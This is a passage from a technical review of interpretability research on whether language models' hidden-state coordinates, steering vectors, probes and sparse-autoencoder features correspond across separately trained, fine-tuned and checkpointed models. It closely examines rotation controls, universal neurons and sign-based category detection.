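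The paper plots these effects as curves and bars but doesn't give an overall number for how much of the steering effect remains after transfer. It tests transfer only within the two families whose tokens had matched well, so Gemma 2 would have been a harder test. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) later used Emb2Emb to move a probe's vector from a model trained on one task to a general reasoning model with 14 billion parameters.

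Shared tokens can show whether a direction in one model has a usable translation in another. They don't show which individual coordinates correspond, because each token's vector is spread over all the coordinates. When the matrix A maps a vector v from the 1B model to the 8B model, each coordinate of Av is a weighted sum of all 2,048 coordinates of v.

### Linear maps between hidden states

Maps that predict one model's hidden states from another's also work across widths, because the matrix M doesn't have to be square:

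h_B ≈ M h_A + b

For Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, M has about 3.5 million entries. If M is fitted on fewer than 2,304 tokens, it can usually reproduce Qwen's hidden states for those tokens exactly, even if the two models have nothing in common, so only its accuracy on new text is evidence that they do.

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted maps in both directions between the hidden states of a smaller and a larger model. They then ran the early layers of one model, mapped the hidden states into the other model's space and ran that model's remaining layers. The table gives the next-token prediction loss, where lower is better. In the last column, the hidden states go from the large model's space to the small model's and back.

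| Models | Widths | Small alone | Large alone | Small, then large | Large, then small | Large, there and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m and 160m | 512, 768 | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 768, 1,024 | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 2.81 |
| Gemma-2-2B and 9B | 2,304, 3,584 | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.66 |

The combined models still predict text, so the maps carry over much of the information the second model uses. But no combined model does better than the small model on its own, and most are clearly worse than either original model.

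The last column shows that the larger models' hidden states are preserved fairly well when they are mapped into fewer dimensions and back. Mapping the small model's hidden states into the large model's space and back raised the loss by less than 1% in all three pairs. We can learn little about the large model from this second result, because Chen and colleagues had trained their maps to undo each other, and even zero-padding followed by truncation recovers a vector exactly, turning (3, 4) into (3, 4, 0) and back.

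The narrower width limits what else a map can transfer. Chen and colleagues used their maps to convert a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for Gemma-2-2B into one for the 9B model. The converted SAE left 21% to 42% of the variance in the larger model's hidden states unexplained, partly because it can read and write only a 2,304-dimensional slice of a 3,584-dimensional space. Converted SAEs were more useful as a starting point for training new ones. For the Pythia pair, this took 30% to 50% less computation to explain about 90% of the variance.

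*VERS* reports a similar problem with reconstructing hidden states. Its tools describe the states of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and reconstruct them from the descriptions, keeping 0.632 of the variance. The same tools kept only 0.334 to 0.386 when applied through linear maps to the 8B and 30B models. A single steering direction did transfer to every size, but moving one useful direction is much easier than translating the whole hidden state.

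A good fit on new text shows that one model's hidden states linearly encode much of the information in the other's. It doesn't show which coordinates correspond, because M can absorb any rotation. If the wide model is the V₂ lift of the narrow one, the perfect map is V₂ itself, which sends coordinate 2 of the narrow model to two coordinates of the wide one. For other lifts, the perfect map mixes all the coordinates.

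### Steering and probing through fitted maps

Chen and colleagues also tested steering, using vectors that make a model answer in another language. Vectors moved from Gemma-2-2B to the 9B model worked about as well as the 9B model's own for some languages and hardly at all for others. Few cases fell in between, so an average over languages would hide the split.

A steering vector is a displacement, so the map's offset should cancel when the vector is transferred. Chen and colleagues leave the offset out, but *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025), which also moves steering vectors from small models to larger ones, writes the transferred vector as Av + p, where p is the offset. Under this formula, a steering vector of zero would push the target model by p.

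Transfer between families is less reliable. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* fitted maps between the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B on 12,800 neutral texts. The maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance in the target model's hidden states on new neutral text, but only 13% to 47% on the texts used to test truthfulness and sentiment.

Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's accuracy above chance. That range overstates how well they transferred, because the target's own probes were nearly perfect and accuracy is less sensitive to differences near its maximum. The transferred probes kept 65% to 79% of the target probe's separation between the two classes. Transferred steering vectors were less consistent, keeping between 44% and 93% of the effect of the target's own vector. Nine of the twelve comparisons were inconclusive under the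 thresholds the researchers had set in advance for calling a concept "shared" between two models. On a third concept, whether the model can answer a question, transferred vectors kept only 30% to 79% of the effect. Some of the loss may come from the maps rather than from real differences between the models, because the maps fit the test texts poorly.

A vector transferred from one model can steer another without pointing the same way as the second model's own vector. Sentiment vectors moved from Llama and Qwen into Gemma had cosine similarities of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own vector, no better than vectors made from shuffled labels. They still produced 72% and 70% of the steering effect of Gemma's own vector, probably because most of that vector's length lies along directions that have little to do with sentiment. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that any coordinate means the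 same thing in both models.

### Features that fire on the same tokens

Lan and colleagues' method also works for models of different widths, because it pairs SAE features by their activity on the same tokens. They used two scores to compare how the paired features are arranged in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. SVCCA discards the directions with little variance, finds weighted sums of coordinates that correlate strongly between the models, and averages the correlations. RSA calculates the distances between features within each model and correlates the two sets of distances.

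For one pair of middle layers, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. RSA was only 0.195, though random pairings scored close to zero. Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Convergence*, repeated the comparison and got peaks of 0.73 for SVCCA and 0.22 for RSA. SVCCA is expected to give higher scores because it can reweight each model's coordinates to find agreement, while RSA uses the distances as they are. Neither result therefore means that the models are 70% similar.

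These scores also cover only selected features. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces and similar tokens, required the two features to share a keyword among their most activating tokens, and allowed each feature only one partner. This left about 10% to 30% of the pairs. Features that fire together may still be arranged differently in the two models. Some sets of pairs had an average activity correlation of about 0.6 but an SVCCA of only 0.03.

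The method tests whether two models have features that respond to the same things and relate to one another in similar ways. A matched feature is still a direction spread over many coordinates, and its number in the SAE's list is as arbitrary as a coordinate's index. Pairing features by tokens also requires both models to split text in the same way, so Lan and colleagues compared only models that share a tokenizer. The method therefore can't be applied to the Gemma and Qwen pair from the start of this section without an extra step to align their tokens.

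Equal width doesn't guarantee a higher score. Llama 3-8B-Instruct and Llama 3.1-8B both have 4,096 coordinates, but their SVCCA score at layer 25 was only 0.3, even after filtering reduced the pairs to 7% of the Llama 3.1 features. The comparison with Gemma is imperfect because layer 25 is a late layer and the two Llama SAEs differed in type and size.

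## Do native axes carry meaning that recurs across models?

Testing whether individual axes recur across models requires a measure that, unlike CKA, depends on the choice of axes. It also requires an estimate of how high that measure would be if the axes were arbitrary.

### The rotation control

A *rotation control* tests whether axes recur across two models by repeating a measurement after randomly rotating one model's hidden states. The rotation keeps all distances and angles, so it preserves whatever geometry the two models share. The score drops if the native axes contributed to it and stays the same if they are no better than random ones. Elhage and colleagues used the same control on a single model and found that the kurtosis of its hidden states fell to 3 after rotation.

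De Varda and colleagues ran it on pairs of models in four steps:

1. Give both models the same 627 sentences, and average each model's hidden states over the tokens of each sentence.
2. On 60% of the sentences, pair every coordinate of the target model with the source coordinate that has the highest correlation with it, ignoring the sign.
3. On another 20% of the sentences, calculate the correlation within each pair, reversing the source coordinate if it was negatively correlated in step 2. The score is the average over all target coordinates.
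4. Rotate the source model's hidden states at random and repeat steps 2 and 3. Do this with ten different rotations.

Step 3 needs sentences that were not used for pairing. Over the roughly 376 pairing sentences, two unrelated coordinates would typically have a correlation of about 0.05, positive or negative. The best of 768 unrelated candidates would reach about 0.17 by chance, but that high a correlation would not be expected on new sentences.

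### Results for pairs of language models

The 12 models come from the GPT-2, LLaMA-3.2, Gemma-3, Qwen-3, Pythia and Mamba families and range from 124 million to 3 billion parameters. Mamba is a state-space model, which has a residual stream but no attention. The team compared 12 pairs, matching Pythia-160M with each of the other 11 models and with a second Pythia-160M trained from a different seed. They scored each pair in both directions and averaged the scores over four depths.

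The average score was 0.27 in the native axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The gap was 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027), was positive in all 12 pairs, and was about the same size at every depth. Smaller rotations lowered the score by less.

More than nine-tenths of the score therefore does not depend on the native axes. This is probably because a few strong directions account for much of the variation between sentences in every model. Almost any axis picks up some of that variation, and with hundreds of candidates, one will always fit fairly well. Even in the native axes, a correlation of 0.27 means that two matched coordinates share only about 7% of their variance.

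The consistency of the gap is more impressive than its size, but the 12 pairs are not independent tests. They all include Pythia-160M, so an oddity of that model would show up in every pair. The second Pythia-160M matched the first better than any other model did, with a native score of 0.30, but rotation reduced this score by about as much as it reduced the others. Sharing an architecture and size therefore made the two models more alike overall, but did not noticeably increase the advantage of native axes over rotated ones.

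The result supports only the claim that some axes in one model resemble axes somewhere in another model more than random axes would. It doesn't support index agreement, because step 2 searches every index and most of the model pairs differ in width.

### Growth during training

If training creates these axes, the gap should be close to zero at the start. De Varda and colleagues tested this on pairs of Pythia models that differed only in seed and the order of their training data. They measured 29 checkpoints at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

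Before training, the average gap was 0.003, which is not clearly different from zero. By the last checkpoint it was 0.014, ranging from 0.009 to 0.017 across the five sizes. Most of the increase came after about 30,000 of the 143,000 steps. These pairs don't depend on Pythia-160M alone, so they also partly address the concern about using one reference model.

In the four larger model sizes, the native, rotated and optimally rotated scores all peaked after 500 to 2,000 steps, dropped, and then partly recovered, while the gap kept growing slowly. A high matching score at one checkpoint is therefore a sign of special axes only if the rotated score is lower.

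Growth during training fits the explanation that Adam favours the native axes, but the experiment didn't vary the optimiser.

### Brain responses and linguistic features

The same procedure works with any target that responds to sentences, including the human brain. De Varda and colleagues used brain scans of nine people who had read the same 627 sentences in two experiments. The targets were voxels, small cubes of brain tissue, in each person's language areas. The score fell from 0.065 in the native axes to 0.054 after rotation in the first experiment, and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the second. All 12 models scored lower after rotation in both experiments.

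The low scores are partly due to noisy measurements. Two scans of the same voxel on the same sentences correlated at only 0.089 on average in one experiment and 0.131 in the other, even though the team had kept the most reliable fifth of the voxels. The effect in the second experiment becomes marginal if coordinates may match only when their correlation is positive. The researchers trace this to late layers of the largest GPT-2, where all coordinates vary together with the same sign.

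A third set of targets was used to test whether single axes correspond to properties that people can name. For each property, the method picks the one coordinate that predicts it best.

| Feature set | What a coordinate has to predict | Gap, native minus rotated | Models with a positive gap | Score after the best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wug | whether an invented word has the right ending | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.678 |
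| BLiMP | whether a sentence is grammatical | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.778 |
| Hypernymy | whether a category is right (caterpillars are insects, not gems) | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.590 |
| Perceptual ratings | how strongly a word relates to sight, hearing and four other senses | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.598 |
| Affective ratings | how pleasant, exciting and controllable a word's meaning is | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.603 |

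Native axes recur slightly more often than random ones and also carry slightly more content. The content advantage is less consistent across models. On every feature set except BLiMP, random axes carry more content than native ones in one to three models.

### How far the native axes are from the best ones

The last column of the table comes from a fitted rotation. The researchers started from the native axes, adjusted the rotation step by step to raise the score, and then measured the result on new data. For a single yes-or-no property, this amounts to finding the direction that best separates the two answers, much as a probe would, and turning one axis to point along it.

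The best rotation beat the native axes for all 12 models on every target. The researchers describe the difference as large for models and linguistic features and smaller for the brain. When they included all the voxels in the language areas, random axes, native axes and the best rotation scored 0.037, 0.044 and 0.057 in the first experiment and 0.036, 0.047 and 0.067 in the second. In both, the native score was about a third of the way from the random score to the best one. The true optimum may be higher, because a search that starts from the native axes can stop before reaching it.

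Comparing the native axes only with a separate rotation for each property would be unfair, because the same native axes are used for every property. The researchers therefore also fitted a single rotation to all 16 feature tasks, and its scores were within 0.015 of those from the separate rotations. That isn't surprising, because the tasks contain only 23 quantities to predict and even the narrowest model has 768 axes. But it rules out the possibility that the native axes score lower only because they are a compromise between these tasks.

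The team calls the native axes "partially canonical". This is accurate as long as readers remember how small the part is.

The researchers also trained linear readouts to predict the same features. In every model, the weights were concentrated on fewer coordinates in the native axes than in randomly rotated ones. The researchers suggest that this could reduce interference between features, but they didn't test it.

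### Could a few coordinates explain the gap?

Outlier coordinates could produce a gap like this even if every other axis were arbitrary. Suppose a model has 768 coordinates, one with a standard deviation of 100 and the others with a standard deviation of 1. A random rotation spreads the outlier over all the axes, adding a component with a standard deviation of about 100/√768 ≈ 3.6 to each. Every rotated axis then has a correlation of about 0.96 with the outlier, positive or negative, so all 768 are near-copies of one coordinate. The score would drop because the other 767 native coordinates were no longer available to match separately, whether or not they recur in other models.

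De Varda and colleagues took two precautions against large values. They left out the first token of each sentence, and the last if it was punctuation or a special token, because these tokens had much larger hidden states than the rest and inflated the results. This removes most massive activations but not residual sinks, which affect nearly every token. They also rescaled each coordinate to the same standard deviation. If they did this before rotating, as the order of their description suggests, the outlier in the example would add only about 0.036 to each axis, which would mostly remove the problem.

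The supplement includes checks of different depths, all 12 grammar tasks, a wider set of voxels and the shared rotation, but none that removes outlier coordinates. Repeating the comparison without each model's outliers would be easy and would settle the matter.

The average also doesn't show how the effect is distributed across coordinates. A gap of 0.021 could mean that every coordinate matches slightly better than a random axis does, in which case no individual coordinate would be worth looking up in another model. It could equally mean that 5% of the coordinates match better by 0.42 and the rest match no better than a random axis. Those few dozen coordinates would then be worth looking up.

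### Universal MLP neurons

Earlier work on MLP neurons found the second pattern. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five versions of GPT-2 that differed only in their random seed. They measured the activity of every MLP neuron on 100 million tokens and found the neuron in each other version that correlated with it most strongly. As a baseline, they repeated the search after mixing the neurons of each layer with a random matrix, which is approximately a rotation. They called a neuron universal if its best correlation, averaged across the other versions, exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5.

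Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (about 1.3%) passed the threshold, compared with 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues say that no principle determines the threshold, so the exact percentages matter less than the overall pattern, which is that a small group of neurons clearly recurs and most do not. Universal neurons also tend to match about equally well in all the other versions.

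Many universal neurons have an obvious function. One is active when the previous token contains a comma, and others respond to a particular letter or to medical text. Another lowers the probability of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are usually years. Universal neurons are inactive most of the time and occasionally very active, whereas the values of other neurons roughly follow a normal distribution. A neuron's match in another model tended to be at a similar depth, but it did not need to have the same index within its layer.

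MLP neurons have a reason to recur that residual coordinates lack, because a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. If only 1% to 5% of neurons recur even between models with the same architecture and training data, we would expect a weak effect in the residual stream.

The two effects may also be connected. De Varda and colleagues suggest that a residual coordinate may inherit the behaviour of MLP neurons if only a few of them write strongly to it. If those neurons recur in another model, the coordinate may recur too. They leave this for future work. One test would be to check whether the best-matched coordinates are the ones that universal neurons write to.

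### Vision and hearing

The matching score and the rotation control come from a 2026 paper by Khosla and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour*. According to de Varda and colleagues, that paper compared neural networks for vision and hearing with each other and with sensory areas of the brain. Native axes matched better than rotated ones there too, but their scores came much closer to the score of the best possible rotation than they do in language models. The two papers aren't independent, since Khosla also helped supervise the language study.

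The language team's tentative explanation is that a hidden state for text must represent grammar, word meaning, topic and more at the same time, so reserving an axis for each would be inefficient. Vision networks also differ from transformers in ways unrelated to subject matter. In convolutional networks, for example, a nonlinear function often acts directly on the units that researchers compare.

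### Is this compatible with a random rotation between seeds?

McCann concluded that the rotation between two seeds of Pythia-70m is a uniform draw from all possible rotations. If that were literally true, rotating one seed's axes again would change nothing on average, and the expected gap would be zero. But Pythia-70m is one of the five Pythia sizes with a positive gap at the end of training.

The conflict is real but tiny, and McCann's tests were too blunt to detect it. The one best suited to finding matched axes measured the distance from the fitted rotation R to the closest permutation matrix P:

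‖R − P‖² = 2d − 2 × (sum of the entries of R where P has a 1)

For a random rotation of width 512, that sum is at most about 69, which gives a distance of about 29.8. Suppose matched axes raise the entries of R by as much as they raise the correlations, which is only a rough conversion because the two studies measure different things. An average gap of 0.014 over 512 coordinates then adds about 7 to the sum, and the distance falls to about 29.5. This result is the same whether the effect is spread evenly or belongs to a few coordinates.

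McCann's value of 29.6 lies between the two, but the choice of search procedure alone can change the distance by about as much as the effect would. His eigenvalue test was even less sensitive.

Both results can therefore be nearly right. Two models trained from different seeds differ by a nearly random rotation, but their native axes have a slight tendency to line up. Researchers can see this tendency only when they average over many coordinates and compare the result with rotated axes.

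### Reading categories from signs

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), researchers at Amazon Web Services, make a much stronger claim about native axes in *The Signs Were Always There*. They argue that each coordinate can be read separately, and that its sign carries the content while its size carries only the strength of that content. Their preprint expands on *Bag of Dims*, an earlier version by Nalagatla alone.

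The method requires no training. It runs every token in the vocabulary through the model alone, after the usual start-of-text marker, and records whether each coordinate is positive or negative. For a category such as animals, the researchers choose 50 example tokens. Let p⁺ be the share of these for which a coordinate is positive, and p⁻ the share of the remaining vocabulary for which it is positive. The coordinate's score is

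score = (1 + |p⁺ − p⁻|) / 2

A coordinate that is positive for 95% of animals and 21% of other tokens scores 0.87. The category's "feature" is the list of all coordinates that score at least 0.75, each with its expected sign. To classify a token, the method counts how many of the listed coordinates have the expected sign.

The researchers tested 175 categories, including emotions, metals and programming terms, in four language models. They report AUC, the probability that a random member of the category scores higher than a random non-member.

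| Model | Average score of the best single coordinate | Same score for random token sets (95th percentile) | AUC using all listed coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.877 | 0.631 | 0.9989 |
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.874 | 0.646 | 0.9997 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.871 | 0.648 | 0.9992 |
| Mistral 7B (171 categories) | 0.854 | 0.651 | 0.9983 |

These AUCs were computed on the same 50 example tokens used to select the coordinates. But a stricter comparison on Gemma, with separate tokens for testing, still gave an AUC of 0.990. The AUC was also 0.92 or higher for every category when the non-members came from related categories, such as food instead of animals. In running text, the average AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.96 across models.

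The detection results are therefore solid. Whether they have anything to do with the native axes is a different matter.

### Why signs along random axes would also work

Signs preserve similarity in any set of axes. Computer scientists use this fact in *random-hyperplane hashing*, a way to store a long vector as a short string of bits. Take two vectors with an angle θ between them, and choose a random direction. Each vector has a positive or negative component along it. Only the part of the random direction that lies in the plane of the two vectors matters, and that part is equally likely to point any way in the plane. The two signs differ if the line perpendicular to it passes between the vectors, which happens with probability θ/π (with θ in radians). So

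expected share of matching signs = 1 − θ/π

The table shows what this means for a hidden state with 2,560 coordinates, the width of Gemma 3-4B and Qwen 3.5-4B, if the axes are random.

| Cosine between two hidden states | Matching signs | Out of 2,560 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 50.0% | 1,280 |
| 0.1 | 53.2% | 1,362 |
| 0.2 | 56.4% | 1,444 |
| 0.5 | 66.7% | 1,707 |
| 0.9 | 85.6% | 2,192 |

These counts vary by only about 25 by chance. Two tokens with a cosine of 0.2 would have about 160 more matching signs than two unrelated tokens, more than six times the chance variation. If animal tokens point in somewhat similar directions, counting signs will detect them even if no single axis has anything to do with animals.

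This doesn't show how well the best single coordinate would do after a rotation. A coordinate that is positive for exactly half of the other tokens can't score above 0.75, because p⁺ − p⁻ can't exceed 0.5. The best native coordinates average about 0.87, so they must have the same sign for most of the vocabulary. Rotated axes could be lopsided too, because Nalagatla and colleagues note that hidden states of single tokens have large average offsets, and a rotation would pass part of that offset on to every new axis. This isn't enough to predict whether native or rotated axes would score higher, so the comparison needs a rotation control.

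Neither the detection tests nor the interventions in the preprint include one. Its controls address other questions:

- *Random sets of tokens* score much lower than real categories. This shows that the categories are real, but they would be just as real in other axes.
- *Untrained models* fail, with best-coordinate scores of 0.60 to 0.68. A model that hasn't learned which words are related won't place them in similar directions, so no axes would work.
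- *Shuffled signs* ruin next-token prediction, while the original signs with all sizes set to 1 keep the right token in the top five 56% to 94% of the time. Shuffling sends each sign to the wrong column of the output matrix, which would be just as harmful in rotated axes.
- *A small neural network* that can combine coordinates does no better than logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. But logistic regression already takes a weighted sum of all the coordinates. With its usual settings it makes the same predictions in any rotated axes, so this can't show that coordinates work separately.

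The prediction result may even be better in rotated axes. If a vector's coordinates are normally distributed, its cosine similarity with the vector of its signs is about 0.80, so the signs preserve most of its direction. Outliers lower this figure. The hidden state (100, 2, −1, 3) from the QuaRot example has a cosine of only 0.53, which rises to almost exactly 1 after the rotation to (52, 47, 50, 51).

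The feature tests by de Varda and colleagues are the closest available substitute, because they also select the best single coordinate for a property and they include rotated axes. Native axes had an advantage of 0.018 to 0.054 in correlation. The models, texts and properties differ, so these numbers don't carry over directly, but they suggest that the best of many random axes would reveal most of what a single coordinate reveals about a category.

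### Flipping the signs

Nalagatla and colleagues also tested whether the signs affect what a model writes. For five categories in each model, they reversed the signs of the category's listed coordinates in one late layer as the model processed text, without changing their sizes. They then measured how much the average logit of the category's words changed.

| Model | Change in logit, typical range | Exception |
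|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | −19 to −24 | none |
| Qwen 3.5-4B | −10 to −14 | none |
| Qwen3-32B | −5 to −9 | countries, +1.2 |
| Mistral 7B | −5 to −7 | animals, −1.9 |

These effects are large compared with those of flipping the same number of random coordinates, which changed the logits by at most 4.3 and usually by much less. Flipping another category's coordinates, excluding any the two categories shared, had no more effect than random flips.

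But flipping signs also subtracts a vector. Reversing the first entry of (5, 1, −1) gives (−5, 1, −1), which is the same as subtracting (10, 0, 0). The listed coordinates are those whose signs agree with the category, so flipping hundreds of them subtracts a vector that points towards it. Rotating the hidden states, selecting and flipping axes in the same way, and rotating back should also suppress the category. The effect appeared only when the researchers flipped more than about 200 to 500 coordinates, as one would expect if it depends on the overall direction rather than on individual coordinates.

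The controls also don't match the size of the edit. One control uses the same number of random coordinates, but the listed ones tend to have larger values. Another control forced the listed coordinates to have the expected sign, which had little effect. Most already had that sign, so this changed much less of the hidden state than the flip did.

Detecting a category from a model's coordinates also doesn't show that those coordinates influence its output. In Qwen3-32B, flipping signs had no effect at layer 48 and a clear effect at layer 60, though the category was about equally detectable at both. The researchers think that later layers repair the damage from earlier flips. They also found that the coordinates that reveal a category are mostly not the ones that best promote its words in the output, with a rank correlation of 0.01 to 0.11 between the two roles. Anyone claiming that coordinate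 17 "means" animals would therefore have to specify whether it reveals the category or promotes its words.

### The categories recur, but the indices don't have to

The same 175 categories are detectable in models from three developers, and the method also works on two image models and one audio model. However, the method searches for the coordinates from scratch in each model, so these results aren't evidence that transformers share a common set of coordinates. The researchers never compare the lists from different models, and scrambling any model's coordinate indices would leave every score in the tables unchanged.

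Nalagatla reports only one comparison of lists, between layers of the same model. The Jaccard index, which is the number of coordinates on both lists divided by the number on at least one, was 0.042. He concludes that researchers have to repeat the search at every layer.

He doesn't say what overlap to expect by chance, which depends on the length of the lists. If each list contains a share p of all coordinates, two random lists have a Jaccard index of about p/(2 − p). Chance would therefore produce a value of 0.042 if each list contained 8% of the coordinates, or about 200 out of 2,560. With lists of 40 coordinates, chance would produce only 0.008, so 0.042 would be a weak but real overlap. The expanded preprint doesn't repeat the 0.042 figure.

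Either way, the overlap is very low, even though the indices being compared certainly refer to the same axes. If a list of "animal" coordinates from one layer is nearly useless at another layer of the same model, there is little reason to expect it to work in a separately trained model, where the axes themselves differ.

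## Which models share coordinates because of how they were made?

Independently trained models have no common numbering of coordinates, but many public models are made from other models. Developers usually make a chat model by continuing to train a base model, and they make some small models by removing parts of larger ones. The new model starts with weights from the old one, so coordinate 17, for example, can mean the same thing in both.

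### Fine-tuned descendants of one base model

Fine-tuning starts from a copy of the base model's weights, so at first each coordinate means the same thing in both models. Training then changes the weights in the row and column for, say, coordinate 17, but it never moves them to another position in the weight matrices. Experiments are needed to determine whether the coordinate still has the same meaning afterwards.

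Sweeney ran the same text through pairs of related models and paired their coordinates one to one to make the correlations, positive or negative, as strong as possible. *Retention* is the share of coordinates paired with their own index. A random pairing would retain about one coordinate. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models, he fitted a single pairing to the pooled hidden states from layers 7, 14 and 21.

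| Earlier model | Later model | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | its instruction-tuned version | 100% |
| SmolLM2-360M | its instruction-tuned version | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | its instruction-tuned version | 100% |
| TinyLlama v1.1 | its maths-and-code and Chinese versions | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 100% |
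| Qwen2.5-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 89.6% |

Sweeney's abstract gives a range of 96.2% to 100% for descendants of one base, but that range excludes the last row. DeepSeek's model is derived from the Math model, which is derived from Qwen2.5-1.5B.

The lower figure probably reflects errors in the matching. If 3.8% of the coordinates had changed places in the Math model and none had moved after that, the grandchild would still match its grandparent at 96.2%, but retention fell to 89.6%. As two models become less alike, the correlations weaken and the search makes more wrong matches. Even between Qwen2.5-1.5B and the Math model, the median correlation between matched coordinates was only 0.30. Sweeney also found 29 coordinates in this pair that seemed to have flipped sign on one set of texts, but none kept the same partner and sign across all four sets. The true retention may therefore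 be close to 100%.

This is expected, because every rotated version of a model has the same loss, so the gradient doesn't push the weights towards any of them. Adam's rescaling can still cause some movement. Sweeney says his results describe ordinary fine-tuning and don't prove that an optimiser could never exchange two coordinates.

"Distill" in the DeepSeek model's name means that DeepSeek trained it on text written by the much larger R1. That text doesn't contain R1's hidden-state coordinates, so the model has the numbering of the Qwen model it started from, which has nothing in common with R1's. Its retention against other Qwen models fits this history: 91.5% with Qwen2.5-Coder, 90.3% with the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and 0.2% (about three coordinates) with Qwen2, which comes from an earlier pretraining run.

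### What descendants can exchange

A shared index doesn't guarantee that a tool made for one model will work well in its relative. Sweeney copied several tools between Qwen2.5-1.5B and its Math version by index:

- *Add-ons.* A sentiment add-on trained on the Math model raised the base model's accuracy from 0.549 to 0.844. In the other direction the gain was only from 0.630 to 0.654. No fitted map beat copying by index by more than one test example in either direction.
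- *Steering vectors.* Copied sentiment vectors had 65% to 69% of the effect of the receiving model's own vector.
- *SAEs.* An SAE trained on the base model left 67% of the variance in the Math model's hidden states unexplained, compared with 33% for an SAE trained on the Math model itself. Fitting a rotation first made the copied SAE worse than guessing the average.

Copying by index is therefore a sensible default between close relatives, but the content at each index has changed enough to cost something.

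Sweeney fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B to sort news stories into four topics and another to rate reviews, then averaged their weights. The merged model sorted 91.2% of the stories correctly. When he relabelled the coordinates of one copy before averaging, accuracy fell to 27.0%, which is close to guessing. Independently trained models behave like the relabelled pair, so Li and Shen had to learn changes of coordinates for both models before averaging them.

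The same thing can happen with published models. QuaRot and SliceGPT rotate the hidden state when compressing a model, so a compressed release may compute nearly the same function as the original while sharing none of its coordinates. Shared ancestry is therefore a reliable sign of shared coordinates only if nobody has changed the axes since the models diverged.

### Separate pretraining runs

Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B have the same developer, the same width and almost the same name. Sweeney tested whether the hidden states of one could predict those of the other, using new text and a score that works like explained variance:

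| Map from one model to the other | Score |
|---|---|
| copy by index | −0.971 |
| best reordering | −0.742 |
| best signed permutation | −0.722 |
| best rotation | 0.146 |
| general linear map | 0.467 |

Copying by index does hardly any better than using unrelated numbers, which would score about −1. The two models do share information, since a general linear map recovers nearly half of the variance, but the map has to mix the coordinates to do so.

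A few individual coordinates do better. Sweeney repeated the matching on encyclopedia text, maths problems and Python code, and kept only the coordinates that had the same partner and the same sign on all three:

| Models | Width | Stable pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B and Qwen2.5-0.5B | 896 | 28 | 3.1% |
| Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 15 | 1.0% |
| two separately trained versions of TinyLlama | 2,048 | 10 | 0.5% |

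(For the larger Qwen pair he required agreement on a fourth set of texts as well.)

He then checked whether the paired coordinates affect the output in similar ways. In the smaller Qwen pair, he pushed a coordinate in one model by eight standard deviations, pushed its partner in the other, and correlated the resulting changes in the logits. For the ten pairs with opposite signs, the correlation averaged 0.185 when he reversed the second push and −0.010 when he didn't. Random coordinates gave 0.022.

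The pairs are real but weak. They were found by searching for matching coordinates, and because retention between generations is near zero, the two coordinates in a pair will generally have different indices.

### Drift within one training run

Two checkpoints of the same run share a numbering for the same reason as a base model and its descendants. The only direct measurement of how well the content stays in place over most of a pretraining run comes from McCann, who compared Pythia-70m after 3,000 steps with the same model after 143,000. At layer 3, the fitted rotation R had a distance of 16.81 from the identity, against about 32 for different seeds. Putting this into the trace formula gives

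tr R = (2 × 512 − 16.81²) / 2 ≈ 370.7

and dividing by 512 gives an average diagonal entry of about 0.72, compared with almost zero between seeds. Much of the index order therefore survived 140,000 steps of training.

This drift, a distance of 16.81, is far smaller than chance would produce, because random rotations of this width almost all lie very close to 32. McCann describes the drift as covering about half of the possible rotations, but it covers about half the distance, and far fewer than half of the possible rotations lie within that distance.

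Yet an SAE trained on one checkpoint failed on the other. It explained 0.907 of the variance in its own checkpoint but scored −0.86 on the other, or 0.73 after the rotation. An average diagonal entry of 0.72 in R is compatible with this failure. The squares of the entries in each row of R add up to 1, so if every coordinate behaved like the average, about 0.52 would come from the coordinate with the same index and 0.48 from a mixture of the other 511. An SAE that reads hundreds of coordinates at once would receive badly distorted input. The average also weights all directions equally, so the few that carry most of the variance may have rotated further. A change in the mean or scale of the hidden states could also have hurt the SAE.

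McCann's small bracket-reading model changed less between steps 30,000 and 58,000. An SAE transferred between these checkpoints without correction still explained 90% to 95% of the variance. At the later sites, the distance was about 3, which corresponds to an average diagonal entry of 0.93 at width 64.

At the input embedding, however, the distance was 10.4, close to the random value of 11.3. McCann concludes that most of the drift happens there, but the SAE probably could not have transferred if the axes had turned that far. The model has only nine meaningful tokens and a six-number position code, so its embeddings span at most 15 of the 64 directions. The Procrustes fit can turn the other 49 in any way without affecting the match, which would produce a large distance even if the axes had not turned.

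McCann calls the Pythia comparison a single data point. Step 3,000 is also only 2% of the way through training, when many features may still have been forming. Repeating the measurement at later steps would show when the content settles.

### Pruned models

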